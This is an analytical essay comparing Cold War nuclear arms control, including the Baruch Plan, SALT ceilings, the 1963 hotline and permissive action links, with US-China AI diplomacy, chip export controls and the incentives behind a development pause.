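In June 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, told the other members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to plants that made bomb material. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the plan's safeguards and oversight as unprecedented. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different order of steps.

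| | Baruch Plan | Soviet counter-proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | Inspections and international control of mines and plants | A treaty that bans making or using atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | Once the controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who punishes violators | The United Nations, with no veto for the great powers | Each state under its own laws, with the veto intact |

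Moscow had good reason to think the Baruch Plan would leave it worse off for years. It would have had to open its mines and factories and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Inspectors might also have discovered sites that American bombers would want to hit. Even after the United States gave up its last bomb, its scientists would have known how to build another, while Soviet scientists had never tested one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agreement then collapsed and the United States needed one year to build new bombs while the Soviet Union needed four. The United States would have had a second monopoly for three years. In Powell's model, a gap matters when a rival can turn it into force, as the United States could have done with this one.

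The sequence the Soviet Union proposed had the opposite fault. The United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own, and the Soviet Union was in fact doing so.

Officials on both sides openly compared what each state stood to gain or lose. Baruch said in his speech that a country needs more than words before it gives up "winning weapons". Gromyko complained to the Security Council in March 1947 that Washington wanted to keep its monopoly. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the challenge of the time as preventing an arms race while also letting countries share the benefits of atomic energy. An international authority would have had a say in where reactors were built, and Moscow expected to be outvoted in that body by the Americans and their friends.

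The commission approved the Baruch Plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. Talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the American offer a "pinky promise" to disarm eventually. The description is a little unfair, since a treaty would have contained the promise, but the plan set no date for disarmament and gave Moscow no way to enforce the promise.

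Stalin might have refused any plan. He expected to have his own bomb within a few years, so he would not be permanently weaker without an agreement, and his government disliked foreign inspections of any kind. The failure is therefore consistent with Grieco's view but does not prove it.

### The unequal ceilings of 1972

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published a study of this failure, *The Baruch Plan*, in 1972, hoping it would inform the next round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The first round had just ended with two agreements, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed in Moscow in May. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each side defend two areas against incoming missiles, under equal limits. The Interim Agreement froze offensive missile launchers at unequal levels for five years. The figures below, except those for bombers,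 come from the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021).

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for long-range missiles on land | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Heavy bombers, which the agreement did not limit | About 450 | About 190 |

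Either side could reach its higher submarine ceiling only by scrapping an older launcher for each new one, so the totals stayed at 1,710 for the United States and about 2,358 for the Soviet Union, a Soviet lead of 648.

The bomber figures come from *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), a document attributed to the office of Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser. It gives several answers to critics who might say that the agreement ratified Soviet superiority. The United States was fitting its missiles with MIRVs, separate warheads that one missile can send to different targets, which would roughly double the number of warheads on its main land-based force to 2,100. American submarines were quieter and could spend more of their time within range of their targets. Counting bombers as well as launchers would also cut the Soviet lead from 648 to 388.

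They mainly answered that people should compare the agreement with what would happen without it. The United States had no plans for more land-based missiles, and its next submarine could not be ready before 1978. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine submarines a year and could have had more than 1,000 submarine missiles within five years. If it had also kept all its land-based launchers, its lead would have grown to more than 900. The freeze held the lead at 648 without stopping anything the United States was doing.

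Grieco's formula measures each side's gain against having no agreement. By that measure, Washington had made a good bargain even if it cared about relative gains, because the Soviet Union gave up more launchers than the United States did. Critics compared the two sides' launcher totals, and this focus on relative position is closer to Grieco's own description of states than his formula is.

### Senator Jackson's demand for equality

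Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state, led the critics. A newspaper article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) quotes him as saying "You cannot freeze technology" and arguing that technology could not substitute for numbers in a permanent treaty. The Soviet Union would eventually have MIRVs too, and its larger missiles could carry more of them. The American lead in warheads would then fade while the ceilings kept the United States behind in launchers. This prospect worried Jackson more than the gap in 1972.

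In testimony reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), one witness called the defenders' case for the agreements "basically promissory" because it relied on later agreements being better for the United States.

Jackson attached an amendment to the resolution approving the Interim Agreement, asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. He dropped a harsher proposal that threatened to end the agreement over a large Soviet build-up, and the administration accepted the demand for equality. The resolution became law on 30 September 1972. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, had protested to Kissinger in August, asking how Americans would feel if Moscow added reservations to something both leaders had signed.

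The next negotiators tried at first to balance one advantage against another. In 1974 Washington offered to extend the Soviet lead in launchers if the United States could have more missiles with MIRVs. That November, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed in Vladivostok on equal totals instead. Kissinger told reporters that day that the earlier approach had led into "an area of very great complexity", because nobody could settle how many warheads made up for how many launchers (White House, *Press Conference of Henry A. Kissinger*, 1974). He also said that inequalities that were bearable for five years would be much harder to accept for ten.

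Even with equal totals, the two sides could have different numbers of warheads, and Soviet missiles could carry heavier loads. The totals also left out American aircraft based in Europe. Moscow had wanted to include them because they could reach Soviet territory, while leaving out its own medium-range missiles, which could hit Western Europe but not the United States. It dropped that demand before Vladivostok. Kissinger told the reporters that these aircraft were unsuitable for a significant attack on the Soviet Union, although according to the notes attributed to his office in 1972, they could be used against it.

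The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, including 1,320 missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs), according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The United States never ratified it because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Each government still said it would respect the limits as long as the other did, and the United States ended its commitment in 1986.

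Kissinger made a remark in Vladivostok that bears on the argument from total loss. He said any ceiling the two sides chose would be "enough to destroy humanity several times over", so its exact level mattered less than having one. Yet the two governments had spent years negotiating over differences of a few hundred launchers, which should hardly have mattered if both believed this. They did so partly because Kissinger wanted later reductions to start from equal numbers, but the shared danger clearly had not stopped American politicians from comparing totals.

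### A telephone line without a telephone

Agreements about accidents were much easier to reach. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963, the two governments signed an agreement to create a direct line, and it was working by the end of August. This hotline sent written text by teleprinter.

Neither side gained much from the hotline that it could use against the other, and both gained about equally, so even a high k was no reason to refuse. Free-riding was impossible because the line worked only if both sides operated it. The two leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards it to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flight for an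 attack. The emergency channel for AI incidents that US and Chinese officials discussed in 2026 has a similar purpose.

### Sharing locks with a rival

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962, President John Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe, partly because allied soldiers worked close to those weapons. The allies got better protection against misuse, but the Americans kept the codes.

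That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to hear about them and consider something similar. By some accounts, American scientists also raised the idea with Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes this as sharing technology with the Soviet Union, but there is much better evidence that Americans shared the idea and its purpose than that Washington handed over working locks or detailed designs. Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to keep control of their weapons, so it is hard to tell how much difference the American information made.

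Sharing the idea of the lock with the Soviet Union served American interests. A lock on Soviet weapons would make an unauthorised attack on American cities less likely without making Soviet missiles more accurate or more numerous. If Washington had kept the idea secret, it would have lost that benefit and gained almost no advantage over Moscow.

The United States was more cautious elsewhere. RAND reports that American policymakers did not want to give Pakistan the technology, partly because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had more control over them. That might have increased the total danger. RAND also argues that earlier contact between experts helped in the Soviet case, and that the lack of it was an obstacle with both China and Pakistan.

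### Why some agreements were easier than others

The Interim Agreement took two and a half years to negotiate, while the hotline agreement came eight months after the Cuban crisis. This supports the idea that rivals agree more easily when an agreement does not limit their forces, but the two cases also differed in several other ways.

| | Did it limit forces? | Did it need inspectors on the other side's territory? | Were the two sides roughly equal? | Result |
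|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | Yes | No | No agreement |
| Information about PALs, 1962 | No | No | No | Washington shared the idea |
| Hotline, 1963 | No | No | No | Agreed |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | No | Yes | Agreed, with equal limits |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Yes | No | Yes | Agreed, with unequal limits for five years |

Verification explains the failure of the Baruch Plan, the only one of the five to fail, at least as well as relative gains do. It was also the only one that required inspectors inside the Soviet Union. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos and submarines, and under the Interim Agreement each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its forces from them. Verification also influenced what the negotiators counted, because satellites could see a launcher but not how many warheads it held. The 1972 notes describe an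 attempt to limit MIRVs that failed partly because Moscow rejected the inspections needed to check a ban on producing them. Launchers were therefore the unit that both sides could check. The Soviet Union had more of them, so the result looked worse for Washington than a count of warheads would have.

Rough equality may matter for a different reason. In 1946 it was hard to design a fair sequence of disarmament steps because only the United States had nuclear weapons to give up. By 1972 each side could destroy the other, so a temporary gap in launchers was less dangerous. But equality was not necessary for the hotline, which the two sides agreed to in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons.

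Domestic politics also affected the result. Nixon faced pressure over missile defence and military spending, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, and Kissinger negotiated through a private channel to Dobrynin without telling senior American security officials. According to the 1972 notes, Congress would never have paid for the full American missile defence system. Washington therefore had few new weapons to trade for Soviet ones, which could explain why it accepted unequal ceilings even if its k was zero. Jackson ran for president in 1972 and 1976, and voters could understand a demand for equal numbers more easily than a comparison of submarine noise. He may have both feared Soviet superiority and seen a political advantage in the demand.

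The ABM Treaty is an exception because it limited forces and still passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2, which shows that such limits were possible under a shared danger. It set the same limits for both sides, and the sites it covered were easy to count. Trouble came when each side was ahead in a different kind of weapon and the two had to agree on how to count them. But these five cases cannot show how much of that trouble came from fear of a rival's gain and how much from the difficulty of checking that a rival kept its promises, because most of them differ in several ways at once.

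### Where AI differs

The comparison with nuclear weapons is strongest for accidents. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) points out that Washington and Moscow could cooperate because both thought a launch by misunderstanding would be devastating. He sees the safety of the most advanced AI as the equivalent shared concern today. He adds that many dangerous uses of such AI also have military or intelligence value, so neither the United States nor China is likely to give them up.

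Governments owned every missile that the SALT negotiators counted, whereas private companies build most frontier models. A president could order locks put on the country's nuclear weapons and let an official describe them in a speech. The best safety methods for AI may belong to a company that wants to keep them from its competitors and from China. A company may also learn before its government does that its AI agents have entered a foreign network, so a hotline between two leaders is useful only if someone tells them about it.

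AI safety methods are also harder to separate from capability than a lock is from a missile. RAND notes that research into how models work has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which especially help Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips. RAND therefore prefers to start with written procedures, such as incident reporting. China might even have more to teach the United States about these than the reverse, because all three of its existing AI regulations required some form of reporting. RAND answers the objection that Chinese researchers would soon discover American methods anyway by arguing that a lead of a few months could still matter if progress speeds up.

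AI also changes faster than missiles did. Kissinger worried in 1974 that a five-year agreement would expire just as both sides' new weapons were ready, which would give each a reason to spend those years preparing for its end. He solved the problem by making the agreement longer. A short AI agreement would create the same incentive, but a longer one would have to cover systems that nobody can yet describe.

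There is also no agreed unit to count. Advanced chips are probably the closest equivalent to a missile launcher, because they are physical objects and large numbers of them need buildings and power supplies visible to satellites. But developers keep finding ways to do more with each chip. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a given model every year. If both countries froze their number of chips for five years, each could still do 32 times as much training by the end, and the country with better algorithms would gain more. Missiles with several warheads created a similar problem in 1972, since each counted as one launcher however many warheads it held. A limit on models' abilities would address governments' fears more directly, but they would first have to agree on a test, and each would have reason to prefer one that made its rival's models look more dangerous.

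## What the United States and China have agreed and refused on AI

Since 2024, the United States and China have promised to keep humans in control of weapons, hold talks and warn each other about incidents. They have not agreed to limit anyone's chips or models, and have so far avoided the question of what such a limit would count.

### One sentence about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, wrote in Mint that this took more than a year to negotiate, although hardly any reasonable person would disagree with it. He explained that Chinese officials distrust American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so China would visibly break with Russia by agreeing to it.

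Neither reason is about who would gain more from the sentence. A government can reject a harmless agreement because it suspects the motive behind it, or because a friendly country objects. Sullivan considers the result significant because it showed that the two countries could manage a risk together while competing. He helped run that policy, so he has an interest in its success. The sentence also gave neither side a way to check on the other.

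American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva earlier in 2024 for their first session on AI risks. Sullivan concedes that it produced no significant results, though the two sides identified risks that needed more work.

### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese government said afterwards that they had agreed to hold talks on AI, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Trump acknowledged that they had discussed "guardrails", but the White House did not confirm any new dialogue.

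They were more definite in September, when Xi visited Washington and both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House also said that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI.

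On the day of the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He was partly right about China, which did not want to slow down either, but Xi used the visit to urge safeguards that would keep AI under human control, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports.

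Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went a little further in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

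### The chip restrictions of 16 November

Six days later, the US Commerce Department closed a gap in its controls on AI chips. The US already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

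A new US rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that files regular reports. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

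The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Treasury, Bessent's department, was therefore preparing to share testing methods with China while it wrote a rule to slow China's training of new models.

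The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day, but the administration may not have intended the timing as a message to Beijing. The week before, Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia over his links to a former executive of a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. The scandal had drawn attention to weaknesses in the controls, which gave the administration reason to act quickly regardless of the meeting.

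### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent is the main source for the promise that humans will take part in military decisions. No written statement from the meeting included it, according to VOA. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts, but Xinhua's does not mention military decisions.

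Bessent's wording also varied between "any military decisions" and "major" operations. A drone that chose its own target would break the first version of the promise, but perhaps not the second if a human had ordered the attack. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

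Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". This is true of the competition to build better models, because the agreement does not restrict chips or laboratories. The Straits Times reports that in the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

Bessent's claim is less true of competition between armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do. Waiting for human approval reduces that speed, so if only one side kept its promise, it could be slower in a fight. The claim would be harder to defend if the two governments made the promise precise enough to slow their forces down.

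Contacts and restrictions both continued after Shenzhen. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States was not trying to strangle China but insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), the two militaries had met twice in November to discuss crisis communication and unsafe encounters. They were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but disagreements within the American administration had slowed it.

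Congress was planning to add more chip controls to the annual defence bill. National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access* reports that the chairmen of three House committees asked for four such measures on 12 November. UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress* says the proposals would increase oversight of chip licences, track licensed chips and restrict access through cloud services. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

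### The refusal to slow down

Both governments have refused to slow the development of AI. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in September, he also urged democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", because he thought a large lead would let them slow down. China's Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupted the global governance of AI, according to CBS News. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told the broadcaster that Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

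Trump rejected the warnings, calling them a "sick conspiracy" and saying that only China was happy about them. So he thought a slowdown would help China, while Beijing thought it would help the United States, though each could be right about a different kind of slowdown.

### Why each side has a pause to reject

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models could do about as much on cyber tasks as the leading models could four to seven months earlier. The table shows how a six-month pause would change such a lead if developers that did not pause made six months of progress in that time.

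| American lead before the pause | If only the United States pauses | If both countries pause |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | China leads by 2 months | The United States leads by 4 months |
| 7 months | The United States leads by 1 month | The United States leads by 7 months |

Washington can object that the United States would lose most or all of its lead if it paused alone, while Beijing can object that a joint pause would keep China behind.

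Beijing's objection is a little puzzling under Grieco's formula, which compares an agreement with having no agreement. If the American lead would have stayed the same anyway, neither side loses ground in a joint pause. China loses ground only if it would otherwise have narrowed the gap. Suppose the United States leads by 5 months and China expects to cut that to 2 over the next six months if there is no pause. A joint pause that keeps the lead at 5 months then looks like a loss to China.

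The United States might make the opposite forecast. If it expects its lead to grow from 5 months to 8 without a pause, stopping at 5 would look like a loss. Both governments could well be this optimistic at the same time. McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, while Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in chips. If they are both this optimistic, at least one government must be wrong, and it may be turning down a pause that would protect its position.

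Pauses of different lengths would be a compromise. If the United States stopped for six months and China for three, an American lead of four months would shrink to one, and a lead of seven would shrink to four. The ozone treaty similarly gave developing countries extra time. But the two countries would have to bargain over each month, and each would need to check when the other stopped and restarted.

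The British estimate is a weak basis for such a bargain, because it covers one kind of task and two models. China could be further behind in some skills and level in others, and both countries' laboratories may have better models they have not released. The assumption about speed may also be wrong, because Chinese developers would make less than six months of progress during an American pause if they learn partly by copying American models.

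The chip restrictions could also slow Chinese developers down. Suppose the new rule removed a quarter of China's computing power and progress fell by the same proportion. They would then make 4.5 months of progress during a six-month American pause. They would finish half a month ahead if they had started 4 months behind, but would still be 2.5 months behind if they had started 7 months behind. The real effect would probably be smaller, since the government can still grant licences and better algorithms can make up for some missing chips.

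This arithmetic helps explain why Amodei wanted both slower development and tighter chip controls. With the controls in place, the United States would lose less ground to China during a pause. The controls would also keep slowing China after the American pause ended, which gives Beijing good reason to distrust the combination.

### Talking in order to learn about a rival

Some Americans support the talks for competitive reasons. At an event in San Francisco in July, Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who handled export controls in Beijing, said that talking gives the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that she also mentioned understanding, and even exploiting, China's vulnerabilities.

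This reason to talk comes from concern about relative gains. A government that follows it may attend every meeting without being willing to give up anything for safety, so a dialogue is weak evidence that the two governments have put a shared danger ahead of their rivalry.

Chinese officials can use the talks in the same way, and the country with the better models has more to reveal. If both delegations come mainly to learn, each will want to say as little as possible. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that the incident channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. McGuire makes a less competitive case for dialogue than Chu does. He thinks it could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence between them.

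### Three explanations of the pattern

Free-riding, concern about relative gains, and weak belief in the danger could each explain why the two countries have agreed on so little, but these explanations lead to different predictions about some of the facts.

| What the two governments have done | Relative gains | Free-riding | Weak belief in the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on an incident channel | Expected, because neither gains much power from it | Expected, because it works only if both take part | Expected, because it costs little |
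| Refused to slow down alone | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Not pressed each other for a joint slowdown | Expected, if each hopes to gain ground | Not expected | Expected |
| Limited China's access to chips (United States only) | Expected | Not expected | Neither expected nor surprising |
| Warned repeatedly about loss of control (mainly China) | Neither expected nor surprising | Neither expected nor surprising | Not expected |

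The first two rows cannot separate the explanations, although they describe the events that people most often cite. The other three are more useful.

#### Relative gains

American officials openly compare the two countries' positions. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said at an event held by the news site Breitbart that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). This resembles the argument from total loss, except that the loss Bessent has in mind is defeat by China. The Straits Times reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

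The details of the agreements fit Grieco's conditions quite well, especially the one about gains that a partner can turn into power. Washington restricted chips for training advanced models but exempted systems that recommend products. The two governments also plan to cut tariffs on equal amounts of "non-sensitive" goods, $30 billion in each direction, so neither side should have much reason to worry about the other's gain.

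Licensed sales of H200 chips to China fit the relative-gains argument less well, because a government that cared only about its lead would sell China no advanced chips. Washington may allow some sales because American companies want the revenue, or because it wants Chinese developers to depend on American hardware. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chip industry. If so, Beijing is giving up useful chips now to avoid depending on a rival, a worry that Grieco thought Powell's model neglected.

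Washington could also restrict chips without caring about relative gains. If it believes that people use Chinese models to attack American networks, it has a reason to make those models worse.

#### Free-riding

A free-riding government should welcome an agreement that binds both sides, because it would be better off under mutual restraint than under none. It should at least encourage its rival to slow down. Neither government has put much effort into this. Trump said he wanted to leave AI where it was. Beijing complained that Amodei's proposal served American dominance, whereas a free-rider would complain that America was doing too little.

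The chip restrictions are even harder to explain as free-riding. They cost American companies sales, and a free-rider avoids paying to restrain somebody else.

Alex Capri, a lecturer at the National University of Singapore, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, the same game that illustrates free-riding. But CBS News quotes him as saying that each country speeds up "to avoid falling victim to the other". A country that fears becoming the weaker side in this way would be uneasy even if its rival offered to pay for all the safety research.

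Free-riding could become more important if the two countries start to share costly work. For now, they share little work that either could leave to the other. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own security, whatever the other does. This would avoid free-riding wherever a state gains more from a precaution than it gives up, though a state with a high enough k may still refuse to act alone.

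#### Weak belief in the danger

Trump's remarks at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen are the best evidence for this explanation. According to VOA, he called AI "almost completely good", though he added that people had to watch it, and he opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. A president who thinks this way will sign agreements that require little of his country and refuse those that require a lot, even if he doesn't mind China's gains.

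Official documents suggest more concern. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* compared 44 documents from American and Chinese governments and companies in their original languages. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But the researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and Trump has since cancelled Biden's executive order, which was an important part of the American material. Governments and companies can also list a risk without saying how likely it is or what they would give up to prevent it.

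Wang thinks the American government considers AI risky but puts technological competition first when dealing with China. This explanation fits Xi less easily. He warned of a loss of control in June and called a month later for AI to remain under human control, yet his government has also rejected a slowdown. In the earlier example based on the model by Roussel and colleagues, once the risk passes about 14%, a state should pause regardless of what its rival does. Neither government is acting as though it believes it should pause. Each may think the risk is lower, or may not reason in this way at all.

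Xi's warnings could also serve a competitive purpose, because the side that is behind loses less from safeguards that apply to everyone. His statements alone cannot show whether he is sincere, and burdensome precautions inside China would be better evidence.

#### How the explanations work together

Relative gains explain better than free-riding which agreements the United States and China have chosen. But concern about relative gains prevents cooperation only when the two states think the danger is too small or too unlikely to outweigh that concern. The same rivalry is therefore a bigger obstacle when they doubt the danger.

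Disagreements inside each government complicate all three explanations. Bessent had voiced disagreement with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, although he later played it down. The military memorandum on accidents has moved slowly because American officials disagree, even though avoiding a collision at sea gives China little advantage. An analyst who treats Washington as a single decision-maker could mistake such a delay for concern about relative gains.

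The incident channel could help show whether rivalry with China or doubt about the danger is holding Washington back. Triolo considers it a necessary first step to make large AI companies report serious incidents, which Washington could do without telling Beijing anything. If Washington refused, doubt about the danger or pressure from American companies would explain the refusal better than fear of China's gains. If it required the reports but would not share them with Beijing, concern about relative gains would be the more likely reason.
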